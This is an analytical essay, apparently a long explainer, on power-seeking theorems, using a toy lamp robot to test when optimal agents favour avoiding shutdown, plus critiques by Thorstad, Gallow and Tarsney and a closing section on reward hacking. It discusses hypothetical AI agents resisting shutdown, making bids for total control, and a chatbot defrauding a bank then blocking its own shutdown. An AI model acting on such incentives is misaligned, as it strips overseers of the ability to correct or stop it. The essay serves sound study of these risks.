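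*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) takes the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with people's. That claim goes further than the mathematics. The theorem shows that most rewards over states make preventing shutdown worthwhile for an agent that is optimal, gives unlimited weight to the distant future and is able to prevent its own shutdown. It doesn't show how often an agent will be able to do so, or whether the agent's actual reward resembles most others.

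### Why the discount rate matters

When an agent discounts, the rewards it receives along the way also matter. At the extreme, with *γ* = 0, it considers only the next state. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* notes that in deterministic environments with independent, identically distributed rewards, no tendency to keep options open then remains. The lamp robot would be choosing between being off and being on with the lamp still dark, and each state is equally likely to have the higher reward.

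For larger values of *γ*, write *w* for the reward of being on with the lamp still dark. With unlimited presses, a robot that stays on collects *w* once and then the better colour at every step. After rescaling, staying on is better if

(1 − *γ*)*w* + *γ* × max(*r*, *g*) > *d*.

If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/2 + *γ*/6. The probability is 0.5 when *γ* = 0 and 0.65 when *γ* = 0.9, and it approaches 2/3 as *γ* approaches 1.

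Other rewards can reverse the tendency. Let *γ* be 1/2, and give the five states the rewards 100, 99, 97, 90 and 0 in some order. Switching off is optimal in 70 of the 120 arrangements, and staying on is optimal in the other 50. A robot that is off collects the same reward at every step, while staying on is worth the average of *w* and the better colour. The gaps between the rewards widen towards the bottom of the list, so the average of two rewards is often slightly less than a reward between them. For example, 99 is more than the average of 100 and 97. When *γ* is close enough to 1, staying on is optimal in 80 of the 120 arrangements of the same rewards.

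This doesn't contradict the theorem for discounted rewards, because the extra step with a dark lamp means that staying on doesn't lead to an exact copy of "off at every step". If the robot also took one step to power down, swapping "powering down" with "on, still dark" and "off" with "red" would match the two paths exactly. Staying on would then be optimal for most rewards at every discount factor.

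Discounting also affects whether an agent has reason to disable its off switch. With *γ* = 0.9, the next ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so preventing shutdown may not be worthwhile if it is slow and gives up reward along the way. Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly seeks power at *γ* = 1 still does so when *γ* is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimality to future work.

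### Conditions and exceptions

The theorems assume that the agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states and actions. They also assume that the environment has suitable symmetries and that the agent follows an optimal policy. Earlier versions also required independent and identically distributed rewards, but the 2021 version does not.

The symmetries depend on how we describe the state. Suppose the lamp robot can use its buttons to settle into any of three positions after switching off, and each position is a separate state. There are now three off states and only two colours, so switching off is best with probability 3/5 for an agent that maximises average reward. Under the theorem, the choice that leads to the larger set of destinations is more likely to be optimal. That choice is usually staying on, but not always.

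The environment may be random, but randomness that affects some options more than others can stop the options from matching. Suppose each button gives the other colour one time in ten, while switching the robot off always leaves it dark. If dark, red and green have rewards of 100, 99 and 0 in some order, switching off is best in four of the six arrangements. For example, when dark has a reward of 99 and one colour has a reward of 100, aiming for that colour gives an average of only 90.

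Partial observation can remove the tendency too. If someone swaps the two buttons at random before each run and the robot can't see the lamp, both colours are still available but the robot can't choose the better one. Whichever buttons it presses, its expected reward per step is the average of the rewards for red and green. If the rewards come from a distribution symmetric about its midpoint, this average exceeds the reward for darkness only half the time.

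An agent may also fail to find its options. Turner and colleagues give an example with two branches and an enormous number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. The right branch has three terminal states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. For most rewards, formal power is at least as high on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error can in practice achieve more on the left. They therefore define a second version of power that replaces the optimal policy for each reward with the best one the agent knows.

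The result also depends on which rewards a designer can specify. Suppose the lamp's sensor detects only whether the lamp is lit. Red and green must then have the same reward, so swapping the rewards of dark and red alone produces a reward that the sensor can't support. Only two values remain, one for lit and one for dark, so staying on is best in half the cases. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this by counting only the variants in the permitted set of rewards, and their theorem requires the swaps to stay within that set.

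Even when every condition holds, the theorem describes a tendency across objectives, with exceptions. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency predicts what trained systems do. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theorem, Turner himself called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such results bear on the risks from AI.

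A third of the rewards in the lamp example favour switching off, and a designer can choose one deliberately by giving the off state a higher reward than any colour. This means setting a single number, however many colours the lamp has. Turner and colleagues accept that designers aim for good rewards and don't pick variants at random, but they warn that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't create a harmful incentive to seek power. Part of the difficulty is that a robot whose highest reward is for being off has no reason to resist shutdown, but it switches itself off at the first step and never lights the lamp.

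## What changes when whole histories are valued

With rewards over states, two-thirds of objectives favour keeping the lamp robot on, however many times it presses its buttons. That share changes if an objective can value a whole run in ways that a sum of state rewards can't. In 2021, Turner extended the counting argument beyond Markov decision processes and compared the instrumental pressure that different forms of objective create. Instrumental pressure is how strongly all the objectives of one form, taken together, favour a behaviour such as staying on. For optimal agents in deterministic environments, he found moderate pressure with rewards over states and strong pressure with utilities over observation histories. He found none with utilities over action-observation histories, as long as nothing restricts which utilities count.

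The extension needed little new mathematics. The exchange argument requires only a finite list of outcomes, a value for each outcome, and an agent that maximises expected value. An outcome can be a whole sequence of observations, in which case the agent doesn't have to observe the full state.

### Three counts for the lamp robot

Suppose the robot makes three presses, and the values in its objective are independent draws from one continuous distribution. If each outcome has its own value, every outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. The probability that staying on is best is therefore the number of outcomes available to a robot that is on, divided by the total number of outcomes.

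With rewards over states, a robot that stays on can produce eight sequences of colours, but only all-red and all-green can be strictly best. The one other candidate is the dark run, so the probability that staying on is best is 2/3, as before.

A utility over observation histories gives each of the eight sequences its own value. Red-green-red can now be the best sequence, even if all-red and all-green are both poor. A robot that is off still observes only dark-dark-dark, so staying on is best with probability 8/9. Of the 362,880 ways to permute nine different values among the nine histories, only 40,320 give darkness the highest value.

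If the utility also depends on actions, darkness is no longer a single outcome. A robot that is off can still press red-red-red, red-red-green and so on. Each of the eight possible sequences produces a different action-observation history with its own value. Eight histories begin with staying on and eight begin with switching off, so the probability is 1/2.

| What the objective values | Outcomes if on | Outcomes if off | Staying on is best, *n* = 3 | Staying on is best, *n* = 10 |
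|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, with rewards added up | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 2ⁿ | 1 | 8/9 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Action-observation history | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With *k* colours and a button for each, the three probabilities become *k*/(*k* + 1), *k*ⁿ/(*k*ⁿ + 1) and 1/2.

In an intermediate case, the objective can depend in any way on the number of red steps in a lit run, but not on their order. With ten presses, a robot that stays on can produce eleven different totals, so staying on is best with probability 11/12. The pressure to stay on grows with the number of distinctions the objective makes among runs where the robot is on, and shrinks with the number it makes among runs where the robot is off.

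The forms of objective also differ in how much the robot loses by being off. Suppose there are ten presses and the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With rewards over states, the best reward per press averages 2/3 if the robot is on and 1/2 if it is off. With utilities over observation histories, the best value averages about 0.999 if it is on and 0.5 if it is off. With utilities over action-observation histories, both averages are about 0.999, and the two best values typically differ by only about 0.001. With this last kind of objective, the robot has a reason to prefer one first move to the other, but hardly any reason to give up anything else for it.

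Turner compares optimal behaviour under a random utility over action-observation histories to random twitching. With ten presses, the best of the 2,048 histories is as unpredictable as eleven coin tosses, one for the first choice and ten for the buttons. A robot with a random utility over observation histories almost always stays on, but its presses also follow no pattern, because each of the 1,024 colour sequences is equally likely to be the best.

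### Flipping pixels

In Turner's own, much larger example, an agent watches a square black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it begins by flipping the first pixel, it "dies", and its later choices have no effect on what it sees. If it begins with the second pixel, it keeps control of the image.

Suppose the image has 100 × 100 pixels. An agent that begins with the second pixel has 49 choices left, with 10,000 options each time. Comparing one image with the next shows which pixel changed, so every sequence of choices produces a different observation history. This gives 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, possible histories, compared with one for an agent that dies. So for every utility function over observation histories, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permuted variants make the second pixel at least as good a first choice as the first pixel.

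An agent can also lose only part of its control. Suppose that after flipping the first pixel, it can flip only the first two pixels. It still has 2⁴⁹ observation histories available, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Full control allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ times as many, so nearly all variants still favour keeping full control.

For rewards over states, Turner shrinks the image to 2 × 2 pixels. The state consists of the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever, so if it maximises average reward, only that state matters. Turner counts 16 final images for an agent that survives, one for each way of colouring four pixels, and concludes that 16/17 of the variants favour survival.

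The correct number of images is eight. Every flip changes the number of black pixels by one, so 50 flips can't change whether that number is even or odd. Only half of the 16 images are reachable, and the share is 8/9. (All 16 would be reachable if the agent could also choose to flip nothing.) The mistake doesn't affect Turner's comparison, because the same small image allows 4⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

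The pressure is better described as moderate by comparison than as moderate in itself. With the 100 × 100 image, an agent that survives can reach about 10¹³³ final images, which is a minute fraction of 10¹⁹⁶, but a majority of 10¹³³ to one is still overwhelming. Rewards over states produce mild majorities in the lamp example because the lamp has only two colours.

If the utility also depends on actions, the imbalance disappears for either size of image. A dead agent can still choose a pixel at each of the remaining 49 steps, though its choices have no effect. With the larger image, it too therefore has 10¹⁹⁶ action-observation histories.

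### Why actions remove the asymmetry

In the lamp example, we can match each history that begins with staying on to the history that begins with switching off and continues with the same presses. "Stay on, red, green, red" goes with "switch off, red, green, red". Swapping the values within every pair reverses any strict preference between the two first moves, so this time the exchange argument works in both directions. Utilities that favor staying on therefore can't outnumber those that favor switching off, or vice versa.

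Every utility over observation histories is also a utility over action-observation histories, one that gives all eight dark histories the same value. Nearly all of these utilities favour staying on, even though the larger collection is evenly split. This is possible because the swap gives the dark histories eight different values, which takes us outside the smaller group. If we allow only exchanges that keep the dark histories equal in value, the share of utilities that favour staying on returns to 8/9.

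So the even split depends on counting utilities that distinguish between button presses that have no effect when the robot is off. Few designers would want such a utility. Someone who wants a red lamp doesn't care which button the robot presses when it is off. Rewarding the number of red steps gives the robot the same incentive to stay on whether we call that an objective over states or over action-observation histories. Turner's verdict of "none" applies to the whole collection of utilities and doesn't make any particular objective safe.

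The split also depends on what "off" means. A program that keeps running with its buttons disconnected can still produce different actions, but a program that has stopped produces none. If we count the absence of further actions as a single continuation, switching off leads to one action-observation history and staying on leads to 2ⁿ, so the strong pressure to stay on returns. The standard model assumes that every action remains available in a terminal state. That assumption matters a good deal here, because most people would describe stopping the program as shutdown.

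Rewarding actions can reduce the pressure to stay on, even when the reward doesn't depend on whole histories. If a Markov reward can depend on which button the robot presses, a robot that is off can choose the button with the higher reward. If all transition rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, staying on is best with a probability of about 56%, compared with 67% for rewards over states.

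Turner also expected little of interest in random environments, but he didn't work out that case, and the exact tie doesn't hold in it. Suppose the robot presses one button and, if it is on, the lamp turns red or green at random whichever button it presses. Staying on can lead to four histories and switching off to two. If one history is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, staying on is better in four of the six possible arrangements, because a 50% chance of 1 is better than nothing. But if all six values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, staying on is better only about 41% of the time. When the robot is on, the expected value of pressing a button is the average of two histories' values, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single value. So whether staying on is usually better depends on how the values are distributed.

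### When observations reveal actions

An objective over observations can amount to an objective over actions. Suppose the robot has a small display that shows the last button it pressed, even when the robot is off. With three presses, a robot that is off now has eight observation histories, the same number as a robot that is on. The pressure disappears, although the lamp and the buttons work as before.

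A complete view of the world can have the same effect. Turner notes that if the dynamics are time-reversible and the agent observes everything, each sequence of actions leads to a different state of the world. This holds only if "reversible" means that two different pasts never lead to the same present. Being able to undo each action isn't enough. In the pixel environment, a live agent can undo any flip by repeating it, but flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order.

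In a physical robot, each button press might leave some trace, such as wear on the button or a slight difference in the movement of the air. If the state includes all such traces, a robot that is off can reach as many final states as one that is on. Even an objective over the final state alone can then value each of the robot's button sequences differently.

If the robot sees only the lamp, however, an objective over its observation histories has to treat all the dark runs alike, so the count is again eight against one. Reversible dynamics therefore remove the pressure only if the objective can depend on the traces.

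### Any behaviour maximises some utility

If utilities over action-observation histories are unrestricted, every policy maximises at least one of them. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a construction like the Markov reward that makes a single policy optimal, but with the history in place of the current state. For any deterministic policy, *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. For example, some utility makes it optimal for a robot to press red whenever the next digit of pi is odd.

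Valuing whole histories creates a problem for arguments that infer goals from coherence. They hold that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. (*There are no coherence theorems* disputes whether any theorem establishes the general claim.) Omohundro's traveller, who keeps circling between three cities, wastes nothing if the traveller values the tour itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the same reasoning to any record of behaviour, since a utility function can always rank the history that occurred above every other history. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that an advanced agent will try to stay on.

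Calling behaviour optimal for some utility function tells us more if we limit what the utility can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, only the final state has value. Suppose the lamp robot, with one press left, turns a red lamp green and a green lamp red. If this behaviour is optimal, green must be at least as good as red and red at least as good as green, so the two colours are equally good. A reward for changing colour would also explain the behaviour, but the theorem excludes such rewards.

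Without that restriction on the earlier rewards, any policy can again be optimal, because the rewards for its actions can be set high enough to outweigh all later rewards.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals. This seems most plausible for an agent that already pursues outcomes but does so inconsistently, since becoming more consistent would help it reach those outcomes. It is harder to see why coherence would have this effect on an agent whose objective rewards its own button presses. Coherence arguments and counting arguments both need a further reason to think that the objective concerns outcomes and ignores at least some differences in how the agent acts.

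### Chess with random scores

Game programmers observed a similar effect well before the theorems about power. A typical chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The program then plays at random if it looks only one move ahead, but it quickly becomes stronger as it looks further, even though the scores contain no knowledge of chess.

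A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which could explain the improvement. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith controlled for this with an opponent that searched equally far and recognised finished games, but scored every unfinished position as zero and broke ties at random. They also tried adding a random number, worth less than a pawn, to an ordinary count of the pieces. Searching five moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, this version scored 63% against the same program without the random number. When both programs also followed sequences of captures before counting the pieces, it scored 97%.

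The explanation again involves counting. Suppose the program looks ahead only to the opponent's reply and has two moves, one that leaves the opponent two replies and one that leaves twenty. Each of the 22 resulting positions is equally likely to have the lowest score, and the program avoids the move that could lead to that position. It therefore chooses the more restrictive move with probability 20/22, or about 91%. With a deeper search, the program also tends to favor moves that leave it more choices later, because the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

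Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001), prove a general version for simplified game trees, in which all positions at the same stage after a given move offer the same number of choices. The program is at least as likely to choose one move as a second if the first never leaves the opponent more choices than the second does and never leaves the program fewer. In chess, such moves are often good. But if every position offers the same number of moves, the program is equally likely to choose any of them. The even split for action-observation histories has the same cause, since the lamp robot always has two buttons, whether or not they work.

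Go may come close to this exception. In *An Answer*, Beal (1994) expected random scores to help in nearly all games people like to play, but he noted that in Go the number of legal moves falls steadily and is almost the same for both players. He thought that counting captured stones in the score might restore the benefit, though he hadn't tried it.

When neither move is better on both counts, the program's preference can depend on which scores are possible. In one of Levene and Fenner's examples, move *a* leaves the opponent two replies, each followed by three choices for the program, while move *b* leaves one reply followed by two choices. The program is slightly more likely to choose *a* if the only possible scores are 1 and 2, but more likely to choose *b* if 3 is also possible. Levene and Fenner also found that searching further ahead doesn't always make the program more likely to choose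 good moves.

The chess experiments show that a program can favour keeping its options open without a rule for doing so. They are weaker evidence about agents that learn, because the program chooses its moves by searching ahead. In Levene and Fenner's model, each search also uses new random scores, so the program doesn't pursue one objective throughout the game. Beal thought the effect could still help with learning, because a program with no knowledge of a new game might start from random scores and make progress in the opening and middle of the game, long before it could work out how the game would end.

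## What the counting results say about a particular agent

If 90% of the objectives in some collection favour staying on, it is tempting to conclude that a particular robot will probably stay on. That inference needs three premises:

- The robot maximises an objective.
- The objective resembles a typical member of the collection.
- The model has the right states, so that the outcomes it counts separately are ones the objective could value differently.

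### Reward as a training signal

Turner's 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* concerned the first of these. He wrote that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat the reward as the agent's goal. In practice, a learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's network, typically by making well-rewarded actions more likely, and the resulting agent need not aim at reward.

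Suppose the designer trains the lamp robot with a reward for red steps, and the left-hand button always turns the lamp red. The robot may just get into the habit of pressing left. If someone later swaps the buttons, it will keep the lamp green. Whether this robot stays on depends on its other habits, and we can learn little about those by counting reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli had already offered a partial reply in 2022. They drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and ask only whether changing a setting of the decision process, such as the reward used in training, redirects the behaviour that results. Let *p*(*A* | *θ*) be the probability that the process ends in one of the outcomes in set *A* when its setting is *θ*. The process is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a permutation *φ* such that, whenever

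*p*(*A* | *θ*) > *p*(*B* | *θ*),

applying *φ* to the setting reverses the inequality:

*p*(*A* | *φθ*) < *p*(*B* | *φθ*).

By the exchange argument, settings that favour *A* then can't be in the majority. If *n* permutations each turn settings that favour *A* into permitted settings that favour *B*, and never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many variants favour *B* as favour *A*.

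The definition of retargetability can apply even to an agent that nobody can steer. A Pac-Man who chooses at random between death, a cherry and an apple counts as retargetable from death to fruit, because fruit is always more likely than death. A Pac-Man who always chooses death is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The player has five possible first actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If the process chooses the first action with the highest reward, at least four times as many variants of the reward favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down. If the player will die unless it climbs down, most rewards assigned to first actions lead to death, while most rewards assigned to where the player ends up favour climbing down and surviving. Retargetability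 can produce opposite tendencies, depending on whether the reward applies to actions or outcomes.

They then consider rewards for the items a player holds at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if this algorithm stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it leave. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable.

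The sword example needs a correction because the possible inventories include a sword and a key together, which beats a key alone whenever both rewards are positive. An algorithm that could reliably find the best inventory would leave the room under all such rewards, without any swap. The tendency to leave is therefore stronger than the argument requires, but it comes from the chance to add to a collection.

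The analysis is semi-formal and depends on what the algorithms can explore. It does not assume optimality, but it does assume that the training process responds to changes in reward in a particular way, which may not hold for a given process. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable, and that highly capable agents may pursue internal goals that vary with their training reward. If so, the counting argument could apply to those learned goals.

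### Simple objectives

Even an agent that does maximise an objective may have an unusual one. With ten presses, a typical utility over observation histories assigns unrelated values to 1,025 histories. No designer would write down such a utility, and training seems unlikely to produce it. A simplicity prior might be more realistic. It makes an objective less probable the longer its shortest description is, and in the standard version each extra bit halves the probability.

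When Turner published his counts for histories in 2021, a commenter asked whether the results would still hold under a prior that favours simpler objectives. Shah first thought they would, at least roughly. Exchanging the values of two outcomes can turn an objective that favours switching off into one that favours staying on. The new objective's description is the old one plus instructions for the exchange, so it should be only slightly longer. If there are *n* suitable exchanges, there are *n* objectives favouring staying on, each nearly as simple as the original.

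But the description must also specify which of the *n* exchanges to make. That takes about log₂ *n* bits, which divides the probability of each new objective by about *n*. The *n* objectives together are then no more probable than the one they came from. For the lamp robot, darkness has 1,024 possible partners, so specifying one takes ten bits, which divides the probability of each new objective by 1,024.

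Shah instead made the weaker claim that staying on would be at worst a little less probable than switching off. Another commenter replied that the instructions for finding a suitable exchange might have to describe the whole environment. If those instructions took 100 bits, the guarantee would shrink by a further factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Shah then retracted his original claim, though he still thought similar results would probably hold in practice.

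His guess is reasonable for the lamp. The calculation assigns ten bits to every sequence of colours, but "always red", "always green" and "alternate, starting with red" need fewer. Several simple objectives require a lit lamp, and few require a dark one. So a simplicity prior probably still favours staying on, but the margin depends on the language used to describe the objectives and could be far smaller than 1,024 to one.

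### Random desires

A different response is to accept that an agent's desires are random and see how much follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a number to each way the world could be, representing how well it satisfies her desires. He chooses the numbers at random and asks whether Sia is more likely to choose some acts than others. By his undemanding standard, she is biased towards one of *n* available acts if she chooses it with probability above 1/*n*.

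Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources.

This is compatible with the counts for the lamp robot, which benefits from staying on because it then has more choices. If its buttons were jammed, staying on would lead to only one outcome, and the bias would disappear. The biases can also conflict, as when staying on offers more choices but the buttons work unreliably. When asked about a particular decision, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

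Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first will delay the milk. A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire such things at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about Sia's desires.

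An obvious objection is that real systems don't get their desires at random. Gallow agrees that critics should target his choice of probabilities, but asks which distribution they would use instead. Anyone who wants to base a forecast on a majority of permuted variants faces the same question, and the debate over simplicity produced no agreed alternative.

### From staying on to taking over

In his 2026 article, Thorstad raised three challenges to the theorem about rewards over states. The first, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the argument for disempowerment starts from agents that pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whereas the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. He places the theorem later in the argument, where it would explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them.

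Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this. Keeping options open doesn't obviously require disempowering people, and Gallow suggests that disempowering them might even remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent might also want power, in the formal sense, in order to help people or save whales.

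The challenge succeeds against the catastrophic conclusion. The fact that most rewards favour an action doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice to take it, or how much harm would result. But a designer who has chosen a bad proxy may be relying on the off switch to correct the mistake, so an incentive to avoid shutdown is a problem even if the robot's reward depends only on a red lamp.

### A shutdown with plenty to do

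Thorstad's "threat durability" challenge is that the danger might be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. The states might represent internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything available elsewhere, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it.

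Thorstad sees a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original count for shutdown is in doubt as well.

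In the lamp example, suppose a robot that is off can choose one of nine pictures to display for ever. With independent random rewards for each picture and each colour, staying on is best with probability only 2/11. But if the designer rewards only red steps, all nine pictures are worth nothing, and the robot has the same reason to stay on as it had without the pictures. Adding pictures enlarges the collection of possible rewards, but it doesn't change the incentive created by any reward that gives the pictures no value.

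So Dreamland wouldn't work as a fix for most rewards that designers would choose. But it does show that anyone counting outcomes needs independent grounds for treating some as different and others as alike. Such grounds often exist for shutdown, because people usually build agents to affect something outside them, and an agent that is off can no longer do that, however many pictures it can display.

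### Variants the agent never had

The remaining challenge, "motivational inertness", is that an agent maximises the values it has and isn't motivated by their permuted variants. Thorstad thinks the theorem must therefore be about luck. If a small change in design or training could easily have given the agent one of those variants, and most of them favour avoiding shutdown, then an agent that seeks shutdown is a lucky exception.

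He doubts that the other arrangements are so close. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who enjoys robbery, but his upbringing gave him good reasons not to be that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more criminal variants without making him much more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, an agent trained on reasonable data could learn that shutting down is better than harming people, however many harmful acts are possible.

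In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". He argues that a result assuming nothing about how people choose rewards shows at most that they should choose them with some care.

If we already know the objective, the variants are irrelevant, so the count can matter only when something about the objective is unknown.

We usually don't know which goal a trained agent has learned. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a goal during training, in the sense of internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains the goals consistent with the agent's training rewards. Under their assumptions, goals in this set can be retargeted away from shutdown in a new situation without changing those rewards, so the counting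 argument applies again.

For example, suppose the lamp robot trains only with red and green, and later has to choose between switching off and using a second lamp that can be blue or yellow. Its training rewards don't depend on how it values off, blue or yellow, so we can swap those three values freely. Staying on is best in two-thirds of the arrangements, even if the robot learned perfectly to prefer red.

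This answers part of Thorstad's challenge, because the variants now represent uncertainty about what training produced. But it doesn't justify giving them equal weight. Krakovna and Kramar assume the goal is drawn uniformly from the compatible set, whereas a real network may extend its preferences to new cases systematically. Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to extend them much as people do. The disagreement is therefore about how training generalises, and experiments can provide evidence about that which further counting can't.

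### Options that power cannot rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad and defends a limited version of the idea. Tarsney drops the assumption that value is a sum of rewards over time. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assumes that swapping outcomes doesn't change the probability of a utility function, and that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance.

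Tarsney concludes that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal. But no such goal can rank every pair of options. When it doesn't rank two options, we need to know something about what the agent wants before we can predict which it will choose. In the example of the lamp whose colour comes up at random, whether staying on is usually better depends on how the values are distributed.

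He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it would without that power, whatever its utility function, so no count is needed in that case.

This can change quickly when success is less certain. Suppose there are a very large number of possible outcomes, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent can make a bid for total control, which lets it choose any outcome if it succeeds and leads to shutdown if it fails. If the bid has a 60% chance of success, there is an 80% probability that it has a higher expected value than a single guaranteed outcome. If the agent could instead choose freely from ten guaranteed outcomes, the probability that the bid is better falls to about 23%. Raising the bid's chance of success to 99% increases that probability to about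 95%, still with ten guaranteed outcomes as the alternative.

If an agent has decent ordinary options, random goals therefore favour a bid for control only when the bid is very likely to succeed. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because reliably removing unwanted tendencies from AI systems may not be hard.

### An agent that writes text

All these counts depend on what qualifies as a separate outcome. Turner and a critic disagreed about this in an online exchange about a customer-service chatbot. If each state contains the whole conversation so far, two different sequences of messages never lead to the same state. If the chatbot writes three messages and has two possible wordings for each, either first message leaves four possible conversations. If every state gets an independent random reward, neither first message is more likely to be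 optimal, and the instrumental pressure disappears.

But the chatbot can affect the world. The critic imagined it persuading a customer to start a process that breaks into a bank and sends the company huge payments. If the bank noticed, it would shut the process down. A chatbot maximising the company's income would have reason to prevent the shutdown, even though the number of possible conversations is the same either way.

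Adding a log of the agent's actions to any environment has the same effect, even if the log is a tiny part of the world and affects nothing else. The log is like the display of the lamp robot's last button. The critic thought it absurd to conclude from this that the agent no longer had the usual instrumental incentives.

Turner agreed that the majority over all rewards on the enlarged states vanishes, because most of those rewards depend on the log, but he replied that a reward that ignores the log creates the same incentives as before. He also expected people to give agents structured goals, so he thought the incentives would still appear in practice. He found the log artificial because it keeps recording choices after the agent has been blown up, while a security camera would record only the wreckage. The critic answered that the agent could instead be shut intact in a box, where its movements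 leave traces without affecting anything outside.

Turner and his critic disagreed more about what to call "instrumental convergence" than about how real systems would behave. The critic wanted to weight each reward by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it. That is the right weighting for a prediction, but it requires knowing what objectives real systems have, and that knowledge was also missing from the debate about simplicity. Until someone has it, an even split in the model is poor evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

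A designer can learn more by asking what the chatbot's actual reward depends on. If it depends only on whether the chatbot's own wording is polite, a chatbot that maximises it gains nothing by interfering with a bank. Rewarding the chatbot for customers' thanks is riskier, even though the thanks are also part of the conversation, because a customer would probably thank it for a large payment.

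## When maximising a proxy lowers the true objective

A company that rewards its chatbot for customers' thanks presumably expects better service to bring more thanks. That may be true of almost every way the chatbot could behave, but false of the behaviour that gets the most thanks. Whether such a reversal is possible depends on how the two objectives rank policies, and whether it happens in training also depends on how strongly training optimises the proxy.

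### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider two Markov rewards in the same environment. Let *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*) be the expected returns of a policy *π* under each. The rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π*′ with

*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

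A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching policies to raise the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The definition isn't limited to optimal policies, because training passes through many imperfect ones and may stop at any of them.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the designer. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The proxy and the true reward are then an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To score higher on the proxy, it has to clean more of the two rewarded rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, and skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms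 but lower on the true reward.

The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random whether to clean. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a value of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected value of 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

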